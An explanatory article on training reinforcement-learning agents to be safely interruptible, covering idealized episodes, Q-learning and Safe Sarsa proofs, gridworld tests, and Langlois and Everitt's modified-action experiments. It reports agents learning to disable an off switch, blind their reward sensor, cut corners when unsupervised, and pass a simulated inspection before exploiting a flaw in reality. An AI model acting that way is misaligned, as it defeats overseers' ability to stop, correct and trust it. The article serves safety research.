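# Training agents on idealized episodes that they never complete

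## Episodes, interruptions and the score an agent is trained on

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward measures how well that went. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm shifts the agent toward behaviour that collects more reward. The reward usually reflects what happened in the attempt, but in a smaller group of methods it reflects how the attempt would have ended if nobody had stopped the agent partway, or how accurate its answer would have been if nobody had read it.

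People who supervise an agent sometimes stop it, and people who receive its answers act on them. If either event affects the agent's score, training favours behaviour that uses the event to raise the score, such as avoiding shutdown or giving an answer that will come true because people believe it. Designers can remove the reward for such behaviour, at least in theory, by leaving these events out of the score. But the score is then based on conditions under which the agent will never work, which has drawbacks.

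### Basic terms

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A robot is in a corridor of three cells. The state is whatever matters about the present situation, here the cell the robot occupies. An action is a move the robot can make, forward or back. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "always go forward". The reward is 1 for stepping out of the far end and 0 for every other move. An episode is one complete run, which ends when the robot leaves the corridor at either end.

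The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach adds 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return, and one that takes 17 steps adds 0.84, so the quicker route wins. With γ = 0 the agent is myopic, and only the reward for its current action counts. (The word also covers agents that maximize reward within the current episode and ignore later ones.)

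*Reinforcement Learning* also interprets discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step. With γ = 0.95 and ten steps per second, the agent can expect the interaction to last about two seconds. Ordinary training therefore already includes a sort of interruption. It does no harm because the agent's actions don't affect the chance of a stop, and the only sensible response is to hurry. Interruptions become a problem when the agent's choices change that chance.

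An action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. If γ = 0.9 and the robot in the corridor always makes the best move after its first move, going forward is worth 1 in the last cell, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the first cell. Going back from the middle cell is worth 0.73, because the robot then has to walk the corridor again.

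A learning algorithm finds these numbers by adjusting its estimate after every move toward a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the value of the best action it could take. Suppose the robot moves from the first cell to the middle one and then goes back, because it is exploring at random or because somebody has taken over its controls. Sarsa's target for the first move is 0.9 × 0.73, or 0.66. Q-learning's target doesn't depend on the step back, so it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

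Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. Q-learning is an off-policy method. It learns the value of a different policy, in this case the best one, so it can also learn from old logs or from another system's behaviour. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* warns that ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous when the agent could incur large negative rewards.

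### How an interruption biases learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines the problem of interruption and introduces it with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is the more important job, so its reward is 1, compared with 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and brings it inside, and it gets no reward.

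This example has one choice per episode, which simplifies the paper's diagram, where going outside is a separate step with a reward of 0. If the operator never came, the robot should carry, because carrying gives a reward of 1 and sorting gives 0.6. With the operator, the reward for going outside is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort.

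The reward function still ranks carrying above sorting, and the operator only meant to keep the robot out of the rain. But in the robot's data, the operator's interventions look like any other outdoor condition, such as a slippery ramp. Orseau and Armstrong argue that the fault is that the learner treats the interventions as part of the task, when they should count as external to it. The size of the effect depends on how often it rains. If rain stopped a fraction p of the trips, the average reward for carrying would be 1 − p, so the robot would switch to sorting only once p passed 0.4. Below that, it would keep carrying but undervalue the work.

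Discarding the interrupted trips and averaging the rest works in this example if rainy trips would have gone just like dry ones. But Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. Suppose, for example, that boxes carried in the rain get wet and are worth only 0.1. A robot that nobody stopped would then average 0.55 a trip, less than it earns by sorting. The remaining records would still average 1 a trip, because they all come from dry days.

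The two authors want an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again. They define safe interruptibility as the property that interruptions during learning do not, in the limit, change the policy the agent learns. The later paper *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates this as the agent tolerating interruptions while it learns and still arriving at the policy that would gather rewards optimally if none occurred again. Q-learning has the property under certain conditions, and Sarsa must be modified to have it.

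### A button that disables the stop

The warehouse robot can avoid the operator only by not doing the job. A more worrying agent would do the job and disable the switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a test for this behavior. A gridworld is a small board of cells, at most ten by ten in the paper, on which the agent moves one cell at a time.

In the off-switch gridworld, the agent must go through a narrow corridor to reach the goal, and one cell in the corridor is an interruption cell. When the agent enters that cell, there is a 50% chance that it must stay there until the episode ends. In the story behind the environment, the interruption prevents the agent from colliding with warehouse workers. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button off the direct path, but this makes its walk longer. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the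 goal and −1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In an invented example, the direct route takes ten steps and pressing the button adds four. An agent that leaves the button alone gets 40 in half its episodes and −100 in the half that are stopped, for an average of −30. An agent that presses it gets 36 every time. If each route is instead scored as if the walk had never been stopped, the direct route gets 40 and the detour 36, because the agent's only incentive to press the button came from the stopped episodes.

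An agent can also gain by getting itself switched off, if a shutdown gives a return of 0 and it expects to lose reward by carrying on. So Leike and colleagues ask for agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption, and they check for this with a second score, hidden from the agent, that equals the ordinary reward on episodes without an interruption. They admit that this score is a rough stand-in. It can fail if the agent knows beforehand whether it will be interrupted, and it could introduce a bias if someone trained an agent on it directly. One conceivable bias is that the agent would benefit from having its bad episodes interrupted, because interrupted episodes would never count. In their experiments, the on-policy learner A2C learned to press the button, while the off-policy learner Rainbow ignored it.

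### The idealized episode and what fills it in

An idealized episode is the sequence of events on which designers score an agent, assuming none of the interruptions or human reactions that occur in deployment. For the warehouse robot, it is a trip on which the operator never appears. For the gridworld agent, it is a walk through the corridor without being stopped. For a system that answers questions, it can be one in which nobody reads the answer.

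The deployment gap is the difference between a policy's score in the idealized episode and its score in real use. A robot that always goes outside scores 1 in the idealized episode. If the operator still comes out in the rain after training, the robot scores 0.5 in real use, so the gap is 0.5. The owner loses only 0.1, because the alternative, sorting, would have scored 0.6.

Whether the owner loses anything depends on why the operator stepped in. If the shutdowns protected a prototype that will soon get a waterproof casing, the idealized episode is the better guide to deployment, and training on the real record would have kept the robot indoors for no reason. But if the rain and the shutdowns will continue, a robot trained on the idealized episode will keep making trips, half of which accomplish nothing.

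An interrupted episode breaks off at some step, and the rest of it never took place. Something has to supply the missing part, and there are five candidates:

- The learning rule. Q-learning's target contains the value of the best next action, whatever the agent went on to do, so an undisturbed continuation is built into the arithmetic.
- Recorded data. Earlier trips that ran to the end show what tends to follow from a given situation. This works only with coverage, meaning that the records contain every situation whose value the designers want to estimate.
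- A simulation. When the operator steps in, the trip continues inside a world model, a hand-built or learned simulator that predicts the next state and reward. Leike and colleagues list this among the proposed solutions.
- A prediction of value. At the moment of the stop the agent receives a payment that stands in for what it could have expected by carrying on, which for a robot on its way to fetch a box is about 1. Orseau and Armstrong credit an earlier paper of Armstrong's with a scheme of this kind, under the name "compensatory rewards".
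- A rare hidden trial. Here the undisturbed episode does take place, but seldom. At random moments a question-answering system's answer goes to an automatic scorer while people see nothing, and only those moments count for training. Such a system is a counterfactual oracle.

The hidden trial gives a measured score, but the system learns nothing from most of what it does. The other four give estimates, and the agent learns from any errors in them.

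### Resisting a stop and steering a grade

The discussion so far has mostly covered how an agent can gain by changing whether an episode runs to its end. An agent can also gain by influencing the grader, the person or mechanism that scores its behaviour. These incentives need separate treatment because a method can remove one without removing the other.

In another of the gridworlds, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. It earns reward for the number of plants that look watered. One cell holds a bucket, and when the agent has the bucket over its head, it sees every plant as watered while the real plants dry out. Leike and colleagues found that A2C and Rainbow both learned to exploit the bucket. Rainbow, an off-policy learner, had ignored the off-switch button because its learning rule discards the effect of a forced stop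 on later actions. But the rule uses the reward as given, and the bucket corrupts the reward.

The people who read a question-answering system's answers can distort its evaluation. Suppose a system earns reward for accurate forecasts and announces that a bank will fail. Depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, so the bank fails. This is a self-confirming prediction, because it came true as a result of people reading it. Nobody interrupted the system, so a safeguard against resisting interruption would have made no difference. It would help to score the forecast using a case in which the depositors never saw it.

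A related problem can arise even when the agent has no influence over the grader. In the absent-supervisor gridworld, a supervisor is randomly present or absent from the start of each episode, and the agent can see which. The agent loses 30 points for crossing a tile on the short route to the goal if the supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. Both learners took the short route whenever the supervisor was absent. Any scheme that scores only some episodes has to account for an agent that can tell which ones are scored.

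### Incentives in the objective and motives in the model

An agent "has an incentive" to press the button if pressing it raises the score under the training objective. The trained model may not have learned to act on that incentive, either because it never came across the button during training or because it learned some other aim that happened to score well.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a dispute among researchers about which aims training tends to produce. Some expect powerful systems to pursue reward for its own sake. Others reply that reward only instills habits of thought, each tied to its context. A third group thinks a system might end up with almost any long-term goal. All three views are justified by the same claim, that a system with the motive in question would behave in ways that training reinforces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*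 similarly argues against singling out reward. The pursuit of reward is a natural guess because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, but several other goals also fit that description. If so, good behaviour in training is weak evidence about motive. The motive still matters because nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, as the follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses.

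For idealized episodes, a model may never resist a stop even if its objective rewards resisting. It may also resist without such a reward, for instance because it has come to value reaching the goal cell itself, and a stop in the corridor would keep it from getting there. Two gridworld agents could walk the direct route in every test, one because stops make no difference to the values it has learned, the other because it has never found out what the button does. If both keep learning for a while with the button on the direct route, and the button is then moved back to its corner, the second agent may well start making the detour.

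## Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Letting the learning rule fill in the missing part of an episode takes the fewest resources, because the designers then need no simulator, archive of finished trips or hidden trials. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this works for Q-learning and for a modified version of Sarsa called Safe Sarsa. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the result as a new angle on corrigibility. A corrigible agent has no incentive to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down through the proper channels.

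### An interruption as a change of policy

To keep the warehouse robot from treating shutdowns as part of its task, Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy rather than as an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, a different policy, such as "stop all motion" or "step back from the cliff", chooses the robot's actions for a while, but its observations and rewards work as before. The training data then looks as if the robot had chosen those actions itself. Off-policy learners can handle such data, since they already have to learn from their own random moves.

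An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should begin. It might respond to a remote control or to sensors that detect a cliff edge, and the designers decide which signals count. The interruption policy π_int chooses the actions during the interruption. The bound θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability that the interruption takes effect at step t. Together they turn the agent's own policy π, called the base policy, into an interruptible policy:

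INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) π_int(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the base policy chooses action a after history h. Suppose θₜ is 0.9 and the operator has just pressed the button, so I(h) = 1. Then the interruption policy chooses the next action with 90% probability, and otherwise the base policy does.

The stop button is allowed to fail sometimes, say one time in ten, so that the robot can explore the yard. If interruptions always stopped the robot at the warehouse door, it would never collect data about the yard, and no learning rule can find the best policy for a place the robot has never been. The bound on the probability that the button works therefore starts low and rises toward 1, so the button becomes reliable in the limit.

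### What the definition requires

The formal definition of safe interruptibility evaluates the base policy on histories that the interruptible policy produced. At each step t, it compares the expected return of the base policy with that of the best possible policy, both starting from the same interrupted history and facing no further interruptions. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of θₜ rising to 1 makes the gap between these returns shrink to zero, in the strong version, or makes the gap's average over time shrink to zero, in the weak version. The weak version therefore permits lapses as long as they become rare.

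Because the definition covers every initiation function and interruption policy, the designers don't have to foresee when or how operators will step in. But it only concerns behavior in the limit, so an agent that satisfies it may still avoid the button for a long time early in training.

It is easy to keep interruptions from affecting what an agent learns if it finishes learning first. Its designers can train it undisturbed until it has the optimal policy, freeze that policy and then add the button that interrupts it. This is harder when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

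### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to show what can go wrong. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, action a earns 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take action b, which earns 0.

Without interruptions, the best policy is to take action a every time, for a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose an interruption takes effect in the second state at least half the time. The return from the same policy is then less than

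1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

The first term is the reward for the first step. The second is the reward for the next step, which discounting halves and the interruptions halve again. The last term counts all later rewards at their full uninterrupted value, so the true figure is lower.

An agent that always takes action b in the first state earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and never enters the state with the interruptions. If it maximizes the reward it actually receives, it will give up the better action to avoid interruptions. If the interruptions later stopped, this policy would still earn 1.8 when 2 was possible. The gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so the policy fails even the weak version of the definition.

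### Three updates side by side

Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa all keep a table with one value for each combination of state and action. After each step, they move one entry part of the way toward a target:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α × target

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The algorithms differ only in the next action that goes into the target.

| Algorithm | Target | Next action in the target |
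|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | rₜ + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) over all a′ | The best action according to the current table |
| Sarsa | rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) | The action the agent really takes, even if an interruption forced it |
| Safe Sarsa | rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′), with a′ drawn from π | An action drawn from the base policy, whether or not the agent takes it |

In the two-state example, suppose that θ is close to 1 and the learned values have converged. The agent takes action a in the first state and arrives in the second, where an interruption forces action b. Q-learning ignores the forced move, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Staying in the first state for one step is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent keeps going to the second state. Safe Sarsa draws the next action from the base policy, which by now almost always picks action a, so its target is also about 2. Sarsa uses the value of the forced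 move. That move earns nothing and the best return available afterwards is 1.8, so its value is at most 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Sarsa's target is therefore at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, compared with 1.8 for staying in the first state, so the agent learns to stay there.

The convergence proof generalizes this. On average, Q-learning's target depends on the rewards, the environment's response to actions and the current table, but not on θ, I or the interruption policy. Interruptions can change how often each entry is updated, but not the value it moves toward. Each round of updates shrinks the largest error in the table by at least the factor γ, on average, so the table approaches the optimal values without interruptions. Safe Sarsa's target also depends on the base policy's own random moves, but these disappear as exploration declines, so it converges to the same values.

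Ordinary Sarsa converges too, but to the values of the interrupted task. Without interruptions it would also find the optimal policy, because its random moves become rarer over time. Interruptions instead become more frequent, because θ rises to 1.

### The conditions behind the proof

The theorems for these algorithms assume a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. A robot that can fall down a stairwell and never get out violates the last assumption. The learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, so that they shrink slowly enough for the agent to keep learning. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while the base policy becomes less and less random.

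The agent has to keep exploring forever, but a reliable button would block that exploration. Orseau and Armstrong balance the two by changing both probabilities over time. On the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and the button interrupts it with probability at most θ = 1 − c′/√n, where the constants c and c′ are at most 1. If both are 1, then on the 100th visit the agent explores 10% of the time and the button fails at least 10% of the time. On the 10,000th visit, both figures are 1%. The probability that the agent explores without being interrupted is then at least 1/n, split among the available actions. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent keeps trying every action forever.

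Another permitted schedule uses 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. With c′ = 1, the button works 93% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start but slows exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. These schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so a faster one may well work in practice.

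The proofs also depend on the table, where updating one entry doesn't change the others. Modern agents use neural networks, where training on one state changes the values of others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. It suggests training more often on experience from long uninterrupted stretches, but leaves this to future work.

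### An agent for every computable environment

The agents that worry people most are far more capable than a learner that uses a finite table. Some writers argue that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. As a counterexample, Orseau and Armstrong construct a safely interruptible agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment that a computer program could describe.

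Orseau and Armstrong start from an agent designed by Lattimore and Hutter, which has a fixed list of all such environments. The agent follows the optimal policy for the first environment on the list that fits its history so far. It also occasionally explores at random for log t steps in a row. In the original design, an exploration begins at step t with probability 1/t, which is so rare that θ could only rise as 1 − 1/log(log t), reaching 0.62 after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability to roughly 1/√t, so θ can rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), reaching 0.93 after a million steps. They also stop the agent from changing its policy between explorations, mainly to simplify the proof.

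The agent moves down the list only when its history rules out an environment, and the true environment is on the list, so it eventually settles on one environment. If that environment were wrong and the agent received noticeably less reward as a result, a long enough exploration without interruptions could reveal the mistake. Such explorations happen infinitely often even as θ rises, so such a mistake can't last. The average gap therefore goes to zero, which satisfies the weak version of the definition.

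No computer could run this agent, and the theorem does not show how long it would take to learn. But the result refutes the claim that intelligence alone must lead an agent to resist interruption.

### The objective matters more than the label

Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit, and that classifying it as off-policy or on-policy doesn't predict the outcome. The results so far suggest that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy ones react to them, which is how Leike and colleagues explained their gridworld results. Safe Sarsa is an exception, since it learns the value of its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

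An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. A modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The policy the agent has learned is called the "virtual" policy, and the one that describes its executed actions is called the "empirical" policy.

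This covers more than Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, because P can depend on the whole policy. P can represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network and lets it act only if it passes. It can also represent a broken motor, or the errors that result when engineers compress a network to fit on a small chip.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent could gain by avoiding such modifications. It could change its situation, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling a switch (an adversarial state incentive). Or it could shape its policy so that the modification doesn't trigger, for instance by looking harmless under inspection (an adversarial policy incentive). They mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

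They then analyse four objectives:

- Reward maximization. Evolution strategies and other black-box searches try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward. If avoiding a modification raises the total, the search favours it, so both incentives are present.
- Bellman optimality. This is the objective of Q-learning. P doesn't appear in its equations, so neither incentive is present.
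- Virtual policy value. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action in its target from the virtual policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Again P drops out, and neither incentive is present.
- Empirical policy value. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the agent executed, as ordinary Sarsa does. It takes account of modifications at later steps but chooses the current action as if nobody could change it. This leaves only the state incentive.

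Evolution strategies, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa are all on-policy, and they end up with three different kinds of behaviour.

The proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa extend Orseau and Armstrong's result to arbitrary modifications, provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. No general exploration rule ensures this, because a modification can block actions the agent needs to try. Empirical Sarsa's objective may also have no solution. In one counterexample, a supervisor replaces an action only if the policy is certain to choose it. Without the replacement, that action looks best, so the agent learns to always choose it. The supervisor then replaces it, and another action looks best. When the policy is no longer certain to choose the first action, the supervisor stops replacing it, and it looks best again.

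*Discovering Agents* (2022), which reanalyses the same setting with causal graphs, notes that ignoring what one knows about the override will generally be suboptimal. Q-learning ignores the override only because its update assumes that the agent will carry out whatever action it chooses. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers exploit such false assumptions, since an agent is easier to control if it is unaware of parts of its environment.

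### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

The Simulation-Oversight experiment shows how much the results of the four objectives can differ. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation. Ten percent of the time it is placed in the one it didn't choose, so it gets experience of both. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting earns −3 in either place.

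Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor replaces the real agent's action with an abort. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended in the same policy. Their evolution strategy was UH-CMA-ES. The average returns in the last column follow from the payoffs and the 10% of misdirected choices.

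| Algorithm | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| UH-CMA-ES | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa started with this policy because of how the program broke ties, and training then made them worse. In their tables, exploiting the flaw in reality is worth 3, because the program records a forced abort as an abort and not as a failed attempt to exploit. So they go to reality and try to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor forces them to abort every time.

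For Empirical Sarsa, the forced abort lowers the value of entering reality to −3, so the agent chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes. It still prefers to exploit the flaw in both places, because its update doesn't link its behaviour in the simulation to the supervisor's response in reality.

UH-CMA-ES finds that link by comparing the total reward of whole policies, although it needs orders of magnitude more data. It behaves properly in the simulation, passes the check and then exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well until its overseers trust it with something more important. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because their failed attempts reveal the flaw in the reward function to the supervisor. This argument holds only if the supervisor's block works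 every time. Neither algorithm has learned to do the task properly, and either would exploit the flaw if the supervisor stopped checking.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also ran the four algorithms on the off-switch gridworld and on another board from the same collection. On the off-switch board, the detour to the button lowers the return by only four points. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives 38 with the detour and 42 for an uninterrupted walk without it.

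The other board has a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank this board to four cells by two and biased the random moves away from the goal, because drunkenness would otherwise do the agent little harm on such a small board.

Langlois and Everitt report 15 training runs per algorithm on each board. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to leave the off switch alone and drink the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES learned to disable the switch and avoid the whisky. Virtual Sarsa was less steady than the others. Its probability of disabling the switch rose at the end of training, and individual runs went back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate they used on the off-switch board is the likely cause.

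None of the four algorithms gets both boards right, because an algorithm either takes account of replaced actions or doesn't. The designers can get around this by choosing which action to record for training. If they record the executed action, Q-learning ignores the replacement. If they record the intended action, the replacement becomes part of how the world responds to that intention, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The designers could record executed actions for the operator's stops and intended ones for drunkenness. But this works only if the replacement depends only on the current state and the policy's choice there. It can't represent the supervisor in the simulation experiment, who replaces an action because of what the agent would do somewhere else.

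Leike and colleagues had already run into this bookkeeping problem. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after they changed their program to record the forced move (up) instead of the move the agent had proposed (left). They also had to turn off n-step returns, a standard part of Rainbow in which the target adds up the rewards from several real steps before using an estimate, so the effects of forced moves during those steps enter the target. With three steps, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, as an on-policy learner would, so leaving this common setting on can remove the protection of an off-policy algorithm.

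### Several agents learning together

When there is more than one agent, interrupting one can change what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi and colleagues, gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam is in the front car and often takes over to brake. Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. It incurs a small penalty, but both cars go faster. Adam can still take over at any time, but when it snows and his car needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake.

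Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm wouldn't solve this. The original definition compares an agent with the optimal policy, but an agent in a group has no optimal policy until the others have fixed theirs. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of single updates. The definition requires the agents to keep trying every joint action in every state, even as θ rises to 1. It also requires that the probability of each possible update not depend on θ, given the current tables, the state and the actions taken.

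Whether Q-learning meets this standard depends on what the agents can observe. Joint action learners observe everyone's actions and keep a value for every combination of them. They meet the standard because once an agent knows all the actions, it makes no difference whether an interruption caused one of them. The drawback is the number of values each agent must keep, since ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every state.

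The property fails for independent learners, which record only their own actions, even in a simple game. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. Interruptions push agent A toward 0 and agent B toward 1, and B already prefers 1. When A plays 0, it earns a reward only if B is not interrupted and happens to explore and pick 0. This has probability (1 − θ)ε/2, where ε is the rate of exploration. With ε = 0.1, A's chance of a reward is 5% if θ is 0 and 0.5% if θ is 0.9, so A learns a lower value for action 0 when interruptions are more frequent.

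El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the property by signaling to every agent whether any agent was interrupted during a step, so that they can all discard the interrupted steps. Discarding interrupted data biased the result for the warehouse robot, because the operator stepped in on exactly the trips that would have gone badly. Their proof rules this out by assuming that the chance of an interruption depends only on the state and the actions, not on how the step turns out. An operator who waits to see whether something is going wrong before stepping in violates this assumption.

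The guarantee also does not cover the final outcome. Interruptions can still make the agents visit some states more often than others, and this can influence which stable pattern of behaviour a group settles into when several are possible.

### Policy gradients and policy search

The theorems cover methods that learn action values and then choose the best action. Many widely used methods instead adjust the policy directly. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if a high return followed it. A policy-search method, such as an evolution strategy, compares the total reward of different policies. In their basic forms, both learn from the return the agent actually received, and an interruption changes that return. Orseau and Armstrong said in 2016 that they didn't know whether all such algorithms could easily be made safely interruptible, and named policy search in particular.

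Experiments give reason to doubt that all learning methods ignore interruptions. UH-CMA-ES disabled the off switch and deceived the supervisor, and the policy-gradient method A2C learned to press the button in the earlier gridworld tests. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a task with three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. A modification favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. Over 100 runs, the methods that learn action values ignored the modification, always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. UH-CMA-ES put 65% of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the best and the middle action and averaged −0.54, the lowest score. It neither ignored the modification nor learned to exploit it, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

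A partial remedy is to drop the interrupted steps from the policy's update. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* for a simulated drone that must reach its destination without hitting other aircraft. They use PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the return, so that the actor can learn which actions did better than expected. When a supervisor takes over, the actor keeps proposing actions that the drone doesn't carry out. The training program sets the actor's credit for those steps to zero, because the outcome isn't evidence of how good the proposed actions were.

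The critic, however, still learns from the returns of the whole flight, including the interrupted part, so its predictions include the effect of future takeovers. The actor learns from those predictions at every step it controls. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, this looks much closer to Empirical Sarsa than to Q-learning, since the agent ignores an override while it lasts but can still learn to avoid situations that lead to one. The agent would have more chance to learn this if a supervisor took over in response to hazards. It had little chance in this experiment because the training program scheduled the takeovers at random and the drone's actions couldn't affect them.

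Conrad and colleagues mainly want the drone to fly well after it regains control. They tell the actor whether a supervisor replaced its last action, and their best design cuts collisions after an interruption by 74% compared with a standard network. Their setting also departs from the theorems, which assume that the state contains everything the agent needs. The drone relies instead on a memory of its past observations, and a takeover changes what goes into that memory.

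Other researchers treat an intervention as information about a mistake and want the agent to learn from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes a method that penalizes the agent for actions that trigger an intervention. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) also aims to teach avoidance, and its experiments measure how often an expert still has to step in. Training an agent to avoid interventions makes sense if the only way to avoid them is to act more safely. If the agent can also reach the switch or hide from the expert, the same training rewards it for doing so. *SafeExplorer* (2026) proposes a policy gradient for robots that a recovery system sometimes takes over, and reports the robots' reward and falls during training. No theorem as broad as the one for Q-learning seems to have appeared for policy gradients in general.

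Recent safety guidance also covers more than an agent's incentives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. Such a mechanism works whatever the agent has learned, so it doesn't depend on a convergence proof. But it can't ensure that people will feel free to use it, as when Bob's car learned how to keep Adam from using his brakes, even though they worked.

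## Estimating the rest of a cut-off episode from recorded data

Q-learning can learn the right values despite interruptions, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Designers often have only a fixed log of past episodes, some of which an operator cut short. They may want to use this log to estimate how much reward an agent would have received if nobody had stopped it, either to judge its policy or to train a new one.

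### Being stopped and being finished

A robot that has delivered its box can earn no more reward, but one that an operator switches off halfway could have earned more. Switching it off is a truncation, which means ending an episode early for a reason outside the task. The log ends in both cases, so a training program needs a marker to tell them apart.

Many truncations have nothing to do with operators. Training programs often reset the agent after a fixed number of steps so that it sees more varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common mistake, which is to treat the time limit as the end of the task and so count everything after it as zero. They recommend bootstrapping, which means using an estimated value of the last state in place of the missing rewards. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, the learning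 target is

r, if the task itself ended at s′

r + γV(s′), in every other case, including a truncation

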